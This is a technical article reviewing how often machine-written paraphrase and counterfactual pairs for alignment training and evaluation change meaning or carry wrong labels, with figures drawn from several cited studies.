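# Checking the semantic validity of machine-generated contrast data for alignment

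## What a contrast pair is and what makes it valid

A contrast pair is two texts presented as either having the same meaning or differing in one controlled respect. Developers use such pairs to train language models, test them and study their internals. People used to write the pairs by hand, but language models now often write them, and developers may train on the pairs without reading them.

In a paraphrase pair, both texts should have the same meaning, as in "Which cleaners are dangerous to mix?" and "Which cleaners should never be mixed?" The pair teaches a model to ignore wording. If the model answers one question, it should answer the other in the same way.

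In a counterfactual pair, the second text is a rewrite of the first that changes one property, the target attribute, so that the correct label also changes. A label is a text's category in the data, such as "positive" for a film review or "refuse" for a request. Suppose the target attribute is harmful intent. A model should answer "How can I check whether someone is tracking my phone?" but refuse "How can I track my partner's phone without them knowing?" A model that reacts only to the word "track" will get one of the two wrong, so training on the pair teaches it to attend to intent instead.

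### Pairs written by people

The contrast pair in its current form comes from research on text classification. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, wanted classifiers that do not rely on accidental correlations, such as one between a film's genre and its reviewers' verdict. They hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to rewrite 2,500 film reviews. Each rewrite had to fit the opposite verdict, stay coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

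A neural classifier trained on the original reviews got 79.3% of original reviews right but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones. After training on both kinds, it got 81.7% of the originals and 92.0% of the rewritten reviews right.

These researchers checked that the workers had followed instructions. They read every rewritten review over four weeks and rejected about 2%, because the verdict had not changed or the text was spam. They also built a second dataset, in which the label records whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For that dataset, they paid three separate workers to check the label of each pair, and dropped about 9% of the data because it lacked a full set of valid revisions. Each revision cost 65 cents and each verification 15 cents.

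Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, applied a similar idea to testing. They asked the experts who build a dataset to make small edits to its test items, usually ones that change the correct label. For example, one item pairs a photograph with a true sentence about two chow dogs standing face to face, and changing "dogs" to "cats" in the sentence makes it false. The edited items around one original form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every item right. Across ten datasets, models performed up to 25% worse on the contrast sets than on the original tests.

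Gardner and colleagues also considered automating the edits. They thought automatic paraphrasing could do part of the job, but argued that edits that change the correct label are harder to automate because doing so usually "presupposes a model that can already perform the intended task". Developers who use models to generate counterfactuals today are assuming that their models can perform the task.

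### Pairs written by models, and label by construction

For *NeuroCounterfactuals*, an early machine-written collection, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a language model go beyond small edits to film reviews so that the text would be natural and varied. In some settings, these counterfactuals improved a sentiment classifier more than human-written ones did. However, larger edits give less control over what else changes along with the sentiment.

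Later work prompts a general-purpose model to write the counterfactuals. Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, note that human editing does not scale. In one version of their method, the model first lists the words responsible for a text's label and then edits as few of them as it can to change the label. They also prompt for rewrites that keep the label.

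Whether a contrast pair is valid depends on which label the edit is supposed to change. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes counterfactuals that explain a classifier, which need only change its prediction, from counterfactuals for training data, which must change the correct label. A rewrite can easily change the prediction without changing the correct label. When Wang and colleagues had people label model-written counterfactuals, the label had changed in 42% to 100% of them, depending on the dataset, the generator and the method.

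Many pipelines nevertheless assign labels by construction, meaning they take the label from the instruction given to the generator and don't check what the generator wrote. For example, a developer might instruct a model to rewrite the question about checking one's phone with harmful intent, then store the output under "refuse". That label is right if the model writes the question about the partner's phone. But if it writes "How can I find my own lost phone?", the training data will contain a harmless question labeled "refuse".

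A model can follow a prompt without producing the intended change in meaning. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses a prompt that requests three rewrites of a passage, each further from the original meaning than the last. For the middle level, the model "may drop one entity, event, or action". A model that drops nothing has still followed this instruction, but its output would be tagged as a slight change in meaning.

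*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) reverses the usual order when making training data for custom content filters. The system draws a label at random, then has a model write a borderline case to fit it. A second model argues for the label to a panel of judge models (language models that decide whether a label is right). If the panel rejects the label, the system sends the case back for rewriting, keeping the same label, until the case passes or runs out of attempts.

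### Where alignment work uses contrast pairs

Most of the uses below involve fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked. Preference training uses these pairs to make the preferred kind of response more likely, either directly or through a reward model. A reward model learns from the pairs to score responses, and developers use its scores to train another model or to choose among that model's outputs. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) make extra pairs by having a model improve or degrade one quality of a response, such as its factual accuracy. They also put two responses under an unrelated question and mark them as tied, so that the reward model learns not to score a response higher for style alone.

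Refusal training teaches a model which requests to turn down. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) uses a generator to turn each harmful political prompt into a harmful paraphrase, which the model should refuse, and a benign counterpart, which it should answer. When such data was included in training, the refusal rate on held-out pairs fell from 32.94% to 4.16% for benign prompts, but it also fell from 91.88% to 87.72% for harmful ones.

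A guard model is a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) trains guard models to give similar scores to a response and its model-written paraphrases.

A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Developers add the vector while the model runs to strengthen or weaken a behaviour such as refusal. To find one, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) averages the activations over queries that a model should decline, does the same for matched queries that it should answer, and takes the difference between the two averages. Any other systematic difference between the two groups also ends up in the vector. For *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), Lee, Padhi and colleagues generated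 4,050 harmful prompts by machine and matched each with a random harmless instruction. They applied only basic quality checks, having found the process fairly robust to small changes in the data.

Paired evaluations test whether a model's behaviour changes when it should and stays the same otherwise. *XSTest* (2023) is a hand-written suite of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones made by minimally editing safe prompts. For *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had a model write benign, malicious and dual-use versions of 115 tasks, along with paraphrases of the dual-use version. A dual-use request could serve either a benign or a malicious purpose. The model so often made the dual-use prompts too malicious or too benign that a second model had to classify the intent of every prompt.

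### What validity requires

Semantic validity is the property of a pair whose stated relation really holds between its two texts. For a paraphrase pair this comes to one condition, equal meaning. A counterfactual pair has to meet three:

1. The target attribute has changed.
2. The new label is correct for the text as written.
3. Nothing else has changed.

A pair can meet one of the first two conditions without meeting the other. For example, a rewrite that turns a benign request into a dual-use one changes the intent, but "refuse" may still be the wrong label because a careful partial answer could be better.

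A breach of the third condition is an off-target change. One of Itai and colleagues' examples pairs a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock with one for a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan. The second request is harmless and correctly labelled, but the subject has also changed from locks to food. Itai and colleagues accept that flipping harmfulness in their templates means changing the content of the request. Even so, these pairs are much more closely matched than harmful and harmless queries from unrelated datasets, and the vectors from them had larger effects on behaviour.

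The "nothing else" condition has to allow changes to more than one word. It is more workable to read it as Kaushik and colleagues' ban on unnecessary changes, under which a change is off-target if the rewrite could have changed the target attribute without it. In the phone pair, the phone's owner and the user's aim both change, and together these changes make the second request harmful. The topic, the device and the form of the question stay the same. A strict editor might still prefer to start from the lost phone, where the user already wants to locate a device, and change only whose phone it is and whether its owner knows.

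### Three standards of sameness

"Same meaning" is less settled than it sounds. Researchers apply at least three different standards, often without saying which.

The strictest standard requires two texts to have the same truth conditions, so that no situation makes one true and the other false. Each then entails the other, meaning that an ordinary reader would take the truth of one to guarantee the truth of the other. "This medicine may cause drowsiness" and "This medicine will cause drowsiness" fail this standard because the second entails the first, but not the reverse. Questions are neither true nor false, so the comparable test is whether they have the same true answers.

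A much weaker standard requires only that both texts have the same task label. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their label-preserving rewrites as in effect "semantically similar", but two film reviews can both be negative and agree on nothing else. Pinneri and Louizos also treat a shared label as shared meaning. They present "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." as semantically equivalent and report that a guard model scored the first 0.98 for safety and the second 0.41. The guard model did make a mistake, since both are harmless refusals, but the sentences differ in meaning because a model that does not know the answer can truthfully give the first and not the second.

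The remaining standard, that both texts call for the same appropriate response, suits prompts best. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, count two prompts as equivalent if a fully cooperative model would have essentially the same acceptable responses to both and a fully cautious one would refuse both. Their codebook breaks this into four checks: intent, difficulty, whether to comply, and what content a reply would release. They give their highest score to a pair in which one prompt asks which household chemicals should never be mixed because they release toxic gas, and the other asks which common cleaning products produce dangerous fumes when combined. The pair narrowly fails on truth conditions, because "household chemicals" literally covers more than cleaning products.

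The opposite failure is more worrying for safety data. "Which cleaners give off toxic gas when mixed?" and "Which cleaners should I mix to make toxic gas?" have the same true answers, but the second states a purpose that should make an assistant withhold the answer.

The same ambiguity affects judge models. One of Mazza and Levi's test policies requires a special reply when a user repeats or rephrases a message three times. In one generated dialogue, the user asks whether adding legs to a parlay (wagers to a combined bet) increases the potential payout, then asks whether it decreases the payout. One judge counted these opposite questions as rephrasings of one message. Judged by truth conditions, this was wrong, because answering yes to one question means answering no to the other. But it was not absurd, since a single informative reply would answer both.

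The right standard depends on how the data will be used. A guard model may only need paraphrases to have the same safety label, but a reward model that scores accuracy must not learn that "may" and "will" are interchangeable. An error rate for paraphrases therefore means little unless we know which standard the checkers used. Four pairs, A to D, show the verdict under each standard.

| | Texts | Stated relation | Same truth conditions or true answers? | Same task label? | Same appropriate response? | Valid? |
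|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Which cleaners are dangerous to mix?" / "Which cleaners should never be mixed?" | Paraphrase | Yes | Yes, "answer" | Yes | Yes |
| B | "This medicine may cause drowsiness." / "This medicine will cause drowsiness." | Paraphrase | No | Yes, "safe" | No | No |
| C | "How can I check whether someone is tracking my phone?" / "How can I track my partner's phone without them knowing?" | Counterfactual, "answer" to "refuse" | No | No | No | Yes |
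| D | "How can I check whether someone is tracking my phone?" / "How can I find my own lost phone?" | Counterfactual, "answer" to "refuse" | No | Yes, "answer" | No | No |

An ordinary reader would treat the two questions in A as the same, though a strict reader could object that some mixtures should never be made because they are pointless, not because they are dangerous. The two sentences in B look just as similar, but a patient who asks about driving tonight should get different advice depending on which one is true. A check that compares only safety labels would accept B. A check that compares only meanings would accept D, because its two questions do differ in meaning, as the texts of a counterfactual pair should. To catch D, a person or model has to read the second question and check whether "refuse" is the right label for it.

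## How often machine paraphrases change the meaning

Language models sometimes change the meaning of a text when they paraphrase it. When people checked 4,452 paraphrases by two models, the share with a changed meaning ranged from 0% to about 21%, depending on the model and the kind of rewrite. When a model does the checking, the reported share is usually close to zero.

### Word swapping, and what to ask readers

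From about 2018, researchers tested text classifiers with adversarial examples, which are texts altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Programs such as TextFooler and GeneticAttack produce them by replacing words with near-synonyms until the classifier's label changes. The programs keep a replacement only if an automatic similarity score stays above a set limit, and their developers presented the altered texts as preserving the original meaning.

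In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested whether two automatic rewriting methods, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserved the meaning of film and business reviews. People compared the reviews before and after rewriting and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The researchers proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid rewrite. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one review, TextFooler changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

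Earlier studies often asked readers how similar the two texts were. Morris and colleagues consider this the wrong question, because readers may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. For example, "Take two tablets a day" and "Take ten tablets a day" are very similar, but they are not paraphrases.

Morris and colleagues then raised the similarity limits until readers' average rating reached about 4. Most of TextFooler's apparent success had depended on the original, looser limits. It produced 7,382 successful rewrites from 9,595 short film reviews under those limits, but 825 under the stricter limits combined with a grammar check.

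Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger survey, with 378 readers, nine word-swapping programs and over 3,000 texts of at most 50 words. Asked whether each review was positive or negative, readers gave the altered reviews their original label 71.86% of the time, which suggests that 28% had become invalid. But readers also disagreed with the original label on 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the rewriting explains only about 17 of those 28 percentage points. Readers chose the original label for 87.5% of the reviews altered by the best program, but for only 55.4% of those altered by two others, which is barely better than guessing.

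Three separate tests of TextFooler show that keeping the label is much easier than keeping the meaning. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), readers rated the sentiment of TextFooler's successful rewrites, and 93% had kept the original sentiment. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, the figure was 85.9%. But its readers gave TextFooler only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning, roughly midway between "somehow" and "almost", and readers in the 2020 study were on average unsure whether the meaning had been preserved.

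Mozes and colleagues also had 43 crowd workers swap words by hand, with live feedback from the classifier and an instruction to preserve the meaning. Of the human rewrites that fooled the classifier, 58% kept their original sentiment, compared with 90% of those that didn't fool it. Two of the programs showed the same pattern more weakly. Changing what a text means can change the classifier's answer, so a search for paraphrases that fool a model will turn up a disproportionate number of invalid ones. A developer who collects paraphrases because a guard model scores them inconsistently has the same problem.

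### Rewrites by language models

Language models rewrite whole sentences instead of swapping single words, so the older rates do not apply to them. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 rewrite sentences from BBQ, a test of social bias, under five instructions. The narrowest instruction allowed changes only to prepositions. The others asked for synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, formal English, or African American English. Two annotators judged each paraphrase, and a third settled disagreements. They rejected a paraphrase if it broke the instruction, sounded unnatural or changed the meaning.

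The table gives the share of paraphrases rejected for any reason and the share rejected for a change of meaning. The second figure is the overall rejection rate multiplied by the published share of rejections that concerned meaning.

| Kind of rewrite | Rejected for any reason, GPT-4o | Rejected for any reason, DeepSeek | Changed meaning, GPT-4o | Changed meaning, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
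| Prepositions | 18% | 35% | 2% | 2% |
| Synonyms | 23% | 38% | 9% | 20% |
| Active or passive voice | 67% | 62% | 21% | 11% |
| Formal English | 8% | 11% | 2% | 4% |
| African American English | 28% | 24% | 0% | 1% |

Most paraphrases were rejected for reasons other than meaning, so the overall rejection rate would greatly overstate the share of invalid pairs. But the figures for meaning may be somewhat too low. The published shares for the three kinds of error add up to 100%, which implies that each rejected paraphrase was counted under only one error. A paraphrase that broke the instruction and also changed the meaning may therefore be missing from the last two columns.

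Many of the errors are small. In a sentence about two people interviewing an engineering candidate "for a software company", DeepSeek changed "for" to "from", which changes where the candidate works. Other cases are debatable. When "missed a lot of work" became "avoided a lot of work", one annotator accepted the change and the other rejected it. Agreement on synonyms was poor overall. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators scored 0.23 for GPT-4o and 0.16 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.76 and 0.92 on prepositions. The 9% and 20% figures for synonyms are therefore rough.

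Chataigner and colleagues compared these rewrites with those from a plain prompt that asked only for up to five paraphrases. A data pipeline might well use such a prompt, but nobody graded its output by hand. Automatic rules classified most of this output as formal rewrites or synonym substitutions. If those labels are right, a plain prompt mixes one of the safest kinds of rewrite with one of the riskiest, but the rules are known to produce many false matches.

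The same doubt applies to results from testing other models on the paraphrases. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on abstract algebra questions fell by nearly 12% after voice changes. Part of that fall could come from damaged questions rather than sensitivity to wording, because human annotators rejected 57% of the voice changes they checked that the automatic filter had accepted.

### When a model or a simple rule does the checking

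*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents call software tools when the input is messy. GPT-5-mini wrote the paraphrases. The pairs of original and altered text were of four kinds: queries with typing errors, reworded queries, reworded tool descriptions, and reworded descriptions of the tools' parameters. GPT-5.4, with no human graders, scored about 50 pairs of each kind from 1 to 5. Average scores ranged from 4.72 to 5.00, and no pair scored 2 or lower.

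They also measure only whether the agent should still make the same tool call. GPT-5.4 gave full marks to the change from "What day is it today?" to "What is the date today?" because both need the same lookup. That is correct for choosing a tool, but the pair would be invalid as training data for a model's answers, since "Tuesday" answers only the first question. Some real errors also scored above 2. One rewrite changed "standard deviation" to "variance measure" and received a 3, although variance is the square of the standard deviation and an agent that supplies one for the other will get a wrong result.

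The pilot by Burnat and Davidson has the same weakness. A Qwen model graded their 20 prompt pairs and gave none a score below 4, and the planned audit by three human annotators has not yet been done. Scores like these mean little until someone has tested the grading model on pairs with planted errors.

Simple rules can miss as many changes in meaning as a lenient judge. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) audited 400 paraphrases that Qwen3-4B, a small model, wrote of maths and general-knowledge questions. They compared the numbers in each paraphrase with those in the original. They found differences in 13 cases (3.25%), all with equivalent quantities, as when "a decade" became "10 years", and concluded that semantic drift was rare.

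That is good evidence about numbers but little evidence about the rest of the sentence, because comparing numbers cannot detect a change from "more than 10" to "at least 10". The sample was also smaller than it looks, because the model produced the same rewording twice for 138 of the 200 questions, leaving at most 262 different texts.

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, filter paraphrases instead of counting errors. They reword benchmark problems in many ways and keep a rewrite only if a validator model decides that someone who had never seen the original would reach the same answer. For example, "half an hour" may replace "30 minutes", but "72 hours" may not replace "8 days". An average of about 20 rewrites per problem pass this check. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared the validator's decisions with human judgments.

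Even a few surviving errors could distort their results, because their worst-case score counts a problem as failed if a model gets any of its rewrites wrong. If 2% of the surviving rewrites were invalid and these errors fell at random, about a third of problems with 20 rewrites each would contain at least one invalid rewrite, and a perfect model could appear to fail all of those problems. On grade-school maths, Microsoft's Phi-4 model falls from 93.4% on the original wording to 38.2% in the worst case. Invalid rewrites could explain part of such drops but are unlikely to explain all of them, since across the models and benchmarks, models lost 11.7% of their correct answers even when only blank space was changed.

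The paper's opening example may contain an invalid rewrite. The original problem gives the thickness of some books on a shelf and asks for the total. One rewrite turns it into a series of smaller questions, and Phi-4 replied that there was too little information. The paper prints an abridged version of this rewrite, which contains none of the measurements. If the full version also omits them, Phi-4's reply was correct and the validator should have rejected the rewrite. Rewrites of this kind also led to the largest loss of correct answers, 48.9%.

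### Recurring failures

Burnat and Davidson tell auditors to lower a pair's score if the paraphrase changes the scope of a request, its audience, the things it names or the form of the output, or if it turns a request for a description into a request for instructions. They call a change in the form of the output, such as from prose to code, a "modality shift". In linguistics, modality usually means how certain or binding a statement is, as with "may" and "must", and a paraphrase can change that too. The table adds this kind of change and three other failures to their list. The last example comes from the audit by Singh and colleagues, and the others are invented.

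| Failure | Original | Faulty paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | "Tenants should give a month's notice." | "Tenants must give a month's notice." |
| Frequency | "The test sometimes misses early infections." | "The test misses early infections." |
| Scope | "Name a side effect of ibuprofen." | "List the side effects of ibuprofen." |
| Lost constraint | "Suggest a quick dinner without nuts." | "Suggest a quick dinner." |
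| Audience | "Explain to a ten-year-old how vaccines work." | "Explain how vaccines work." |
| Named thing | "How do I free up disk space on Windows?" | "How do I free up disk space on my computer?" |
| Form of output | "Describe how to sort a list." | "Write code that sorts a list." |
| Description to instructions | "Why is it dangerous to disable a smoke alarm?" | "How do I disable a smoke alarm?" |
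| Simplification | "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" | "the remaining 3" |

A lost constraint is easy to overlook because the paraphrase reads well without it. The consequences can still be serious, for example when the constraint is a nut allergy. For safety data, the change from description to instructions is probably the worst of these changes. If a developer labels such a pair as a paraphrase, training on it pushes a model to treat a question about a danger like a request to cause it. The model may then refuse the question or comply with the request.

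Simplification, by contrast, leaves the correct answer unchanged. Singh and colleagues call it "reasoning leakage", as when the original problem requires subtracting two from five and the paraphrase gives the result. A sample rewrite from Thakur and colleagues goes further. The original problem is to find the cost of four apples and two oranges at given prices, and the rewrite, in the style of a computer program, spells out the formula for the total. A validator that checks only for the same answer would accept it. Rewrites in this style turned 21.6% of models' wrong answers into right ones, one of the highest rates in the study, perhaps partly because the formula leaves the model less to work out. Burnat and Davidson's criterion should catch such cases, because it requires both versions to be equally difficult.

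### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

A developer who wants more variety may feed a paraphrase back into the model and ask for another. Each round starts from the latest version, so the model cannot restore anything an earlier round lost. "Often" might become "regularly", then "routinely", then "always". Each step looks defensible, but the last version makes a much stronger claim than the first.

In *PADBen*, Zha, Min and Shanu (2025) measured drift in meaning by having Qwen3-4B paraphrase 100 human-written texts ten times in succession and comparing the embeddings of the paraphrases and the originals. Embeddings represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The cosine distance from the originals, which is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction, rose from 0.085 in the early rounds to 0.122 after six rounds and 0.134 after ten. In a separate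 experiment, the distance was 0.068 for texts that GPT-4o had paraphrased once.

The texts therefore kept moving away from the originals, though more slowly in later rounds. These distances can reflect changes of style as well as meaning, and they are not human judgements, so they cannot be used to tell how many of the final texts were invalid. They do suggest comparing every new version with the original, because comparing it with the previous version would show only the latest small change. Starting each paraphrase from the original avoids this cumulative drift.

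### What moves the rate

Paraphrases can lose more content when the original text is longer. In the audit by Singh and colleagues, six paraphrases broke off in mid-sentence, presumably because the model had reached its limit of 96 tokens (words or fragments of words). All six came from the set with the longest questions, where they made up 6% of the paraphrases, compared with 1.5% across the whole audit. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers also gave lower ratings for meaning when a program had changed more words, even though the share of texts that kept their label did not fall.

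The wording of the instruction also has a large effect. When Zha and colleagues asked GPT-4o for semantically equivalent text instead of a paraphrase, its outputs were almost three times as far from the originals, at 0.195. But a narrow instruction helps only if the model can follow it. Chataigner and colleagues told their models to change only the voice of a sentence, yet voice changes had the most rejections of any type. The prompt told the models to return a sentence unchanged if it had no passive form, but GPT-4o did so for only 1.4% of inputs and DeepSeek for none. Given a sentence about two people "trying out" for a soccer team, one model kept the voice and changed "trying out" to "auditioning".

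Asking a model for several versions of a sentence may make it more likely to change the meaning. In the preposition task, DeepSeek produced 3.3 versions per sentence on average and GPT-4o produced 1.2, and annotators rejected DeepSeek's versions at about twice the rate of GPT-4o's.

The choice of generator matters even when the amount of rewriting is the same. In the synonym task, DeepSeek and GPT-4o each supplied five versions per sentence and changed about 26% of the text, but DeepSeek changed the meaning about twice as often. In the voice task, GPT-4o changed the meaning about twice as often, so neither model was safer overall. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but the near-perfect grades in *AgentRobustBench* can't confirm this because another model awarded them.

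The rate also depends on how strict the criterion is, even with the same pairs and the same judge. All 20 of Burnat and Davidson's pairs are valid if the minimum score is 4, but only seven are if it is 5. In one pair that they scored 4, the first question is at what blood alcohol concentration people are typically unsafe to drive, and the second is which levels correlate with impaired driving. The first question asks for a threshold and the second for a range of effects.

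## How often machine counterfactuals get the wrong label

A paraphrase goes wrong when the model changes too much, but a counterfactual can also go wrong when the model changes too little, because the old label still fits the new text. In ten sets of machine-rewritten film reviews, human labellers found that 27% to 58% of the rewrites in each set kept their original sentiment. Pairs of harmful and harmless requests look far better in published checks, but the checked pairs had already passed a filter or were easy to tell apart.

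### What a flip rate counts

The usual measure is the label flip rate, the share of counterfactuals whose label differs from the original's. Wang and colleagues define it as

LFR = (1/N) × Σ 1(y′ₖ ≠ yₖ)

N is the number of counterfactuals, yₖ is the correct label of the k-th original, and y′ₖ is the label a judge gives to its rewrite. The function 1(·) equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match, so the sum counts the flips. If a judge gives a different label to 27 of 45 rewrites, the flip rate is 60%.

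The formula does not specify who the judge is or which new label counts as a success, so researchers use the same name for three different quantities.

Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, measure how often a rewrite changes a classifier's prediction. In their method, iFlip, a language model rewrites a text and the classifier labels the result. If the classifier doesn't output the wanted label, the language model tries again with feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or the words that influenced it most. This repeats until the prediction changes or iFlip reaches its limit on rounds. With Llama 3.3 70B as the rewriting model, iFlip changed the prediction of BERT, a small language model fine-tuned as a classifier, on at least 99% of film reviews.

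That is the right measure for explaining a classifier, but it is weak evidence that a reader would change the label too. Because iFlip stops as soon as the classifier outputs the target label, its results include both texts that fool the classifier and texts whose meaning changed. Mozes and colleagues saw the same effect when crowd workers searched for paraphrases that would fool a model.

A counterfactual used as training data must change the correct label, and if there are more than two labels, it matters which one it changes to. *DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022), an early project that used GPT-3 to write counterfactuals, measured both. Each item in its data is a pair of sentences labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. GPT-3 rewrote part of the first sentence, and a second model filtered the results. Annotators then labelled a random sample without seeing the originals.

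The label changed in 93.3% of the sample, but it changed to the intended label in only 83.1%. A pipeline that took its labels from the instruction would therefore be wrong about 17% of the time. The gap was widest when GPT-3 was supposed to turn entailment into contradiction, where 97.6% of the rewrites changed label but only 78.5% became contradictions. Human-written edits had a similar problem, with 88.2% changing label and 82.6% reaching the intended one.

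With only two labels, such as "positive" and "negative", any edit that changes the label produces the intended one, so the flip rate is also the share of correct labels. When requests are sorted into benign, dual-use and malicious, the flip rate can be higher than the share of correct labels, because an edit can change the label to the wrong one.

### When people do the labelling

Wang and colleagues compared people with language models as judges of whether a counterfactual flips the label. They used short film reviews with two labels, news articles with four topics, and sentence pairs from SNLI, which has the same three labels as in *DISCO*. They generated the counterfactuals with Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion).

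Each model used two methods from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, FIZLE and FLARE. In both, the model finds the important words and then rewrites the text, but in FLARE it starts by naming the text's underlying features. People labelled 45 rewrites for every combination of dataset, model and method, choosing from the dataset's own labels. The 90 participants were native English speakers.

The table gives the flip rates by human labels for reviews and news.

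| Generator | Film reviews, FIZLE | Film reviews, FLARE | News topics, FIZLE | News topics, FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62% | 53% | 80% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 58% | 67% | 84% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67% | 51% | 62% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47% | 73% | 76% | 87% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 62% | 64% | 73% |

The average is 58% for film reviews and 75% for news. By comparison, Kaushik and colleagues rejected only about 2% of the film reviews that their paid workers rewrote. Larger models did not do better, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored below the smaller Llama in every column. But with only 45 texts, a single text changes a rate by more than two percentage points, so many of the differences between models could be due to chance.

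The news figures overstate how often the intended label is right, because a move to any of the three other topics counts as a flip. In one example, a technology story about an email scam aimed at a police chief becomes a story about the same kind of scam aimed at Manchester United's ticketing director. The intended label is "sports", but the story is still about phishing. If a reader classified it as "business", it would count as a flip even though the stored label would be wrong.

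On SNLI, human annotators judged that all 450 rewrites had changed the label, a flip rate of 100% for every model and method. This is hard to believe, because agreement between annotators across the whole study was only moderate (0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance), and even the filtered rewrites in *DISCO* changed the label only 93.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that inserted keywords swayed the annotators. Whatever the cause, the figure should not count as evidence that models rarely fail at this task.

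The other human figures have weaknesses too. The study used 1,350 counterfactuals, and its stated design required at least two labels for each, but 90 people labelling 15 texts each would produce only one label per text. Some people may have labelled more than one batch. The study also compared each new label with the dataset's label for the original text, not with the label the same readers would have given it. The survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues showed that readers sometimes reject a dataset's label even for an unaltered review, so some apparent flips may be disagreements with the dataset's original label.

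### When models do the labelling

Fifteen models judged the same kinds of rewrites. They included the five generators, larger models from the same and other families, and two similar small models, BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on each dataset.

The published differences between judges and people must be the people's flip rate minus the judge's, although the text defines them the other way round. One entry is +44.20 where the people's rate was 100%, so under the text's definition the judge's rate would be an impossible 144.20%. An appendix also gives rates of 85.80% for the judge and 62.22% for people on one set of film reviews, and the main results list that difference as −23.58, which confirms that the order is reversed.

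The judges mostly undercounted flips on news topics and SNLI and overcounted them on film reviews. Overcounting is the more dangerous error in a filter because it lets invalid pairs through. Llama 3 70B found flips in 85.6% of its own FIZLE rewrites of film reviews, while people found them in 42.2%. If the people were right, at least half of the rewrites this judge would have approved had the wrong label.

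Undercounting discards good data instead. On the original news articles, the fine-tuned BERT was the most accurate judge, scoring 95 out of 100, compared with 80 for Microsoft's Phi-4. But on one set of news rewrites, people judged that 80% of the labels had flipped, while BERT counted 31% and Phi-4 counted 67%. BERT may have learned to rely on cues that a light edit leaves in place, as the sentiment classifier did in the study by Kaushik and colleagues. A high score on ordinary texts is therefore a poor reason to choose a judge.

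Wang and colleagues scored each kind of judge by dividing the number of times it came closest to the human rate by the number of times it came furthest from it. Judges from a different model family than the generator, with no fine-tuning on the task, did best, with a ratio of 2.17. Judges with the generator's architecture that had been trained on a stronger model's outputs scored 0.83. Fine-tuned judges from a different family than the generator scored lowest, at 0.54.

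Even the best judge's flip rate differed from the human rate by 22.78 percentage points on average. Actual agreement may be worse than this gap suggests, because the comparison uses total rates, not individual texts. A judge and a group of readers could both find flips in 20 of 45 rewrites but disagree about which 20.

Some rewrites have no clearly correct label. In a rewrite meant to turn a baseball report into business news, Llama 3 70B wrote that the pitcher Randy Johnson "struck out 14 deals in 8 1/3 quarters". The text still names both baseball teams and gives the score. One judge model switched between answers before choosing "business", and a reader who follows baseball might well disagree.

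Wang and colleagues also trained a fresh BERT model on 500 original texts and their counterfactuals, using each judge's labels in turn. On ordinary news, accuracy rose from 76.6% without counterfactuals to between 77.4% and 88.1% with them. On news counterfactuals that people had labelled, accuracy was 30.7% without the extra data, and adding it lowered accuracy in all 35 combinations of generator and judge. Better labels seem to help somewhat, since judges whose flip rates were closer to people's tended to produce better accuracy on these counterfactuals, but the correlation was only moderate for news (0.41) and weak for the other datasets.

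### Why filtered rates look better

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that 94 of 100 audited rewrites had the correct label, a much higher figure. Their system tests whether a classifier relies on shallow patterns, such as treating "never" as a sign of contradiction. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of a text while trying to keep the label correct. A program then checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks that the label still holds. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback on all its earlier attempts, until an edit passes or it reaches the limit on attempts.

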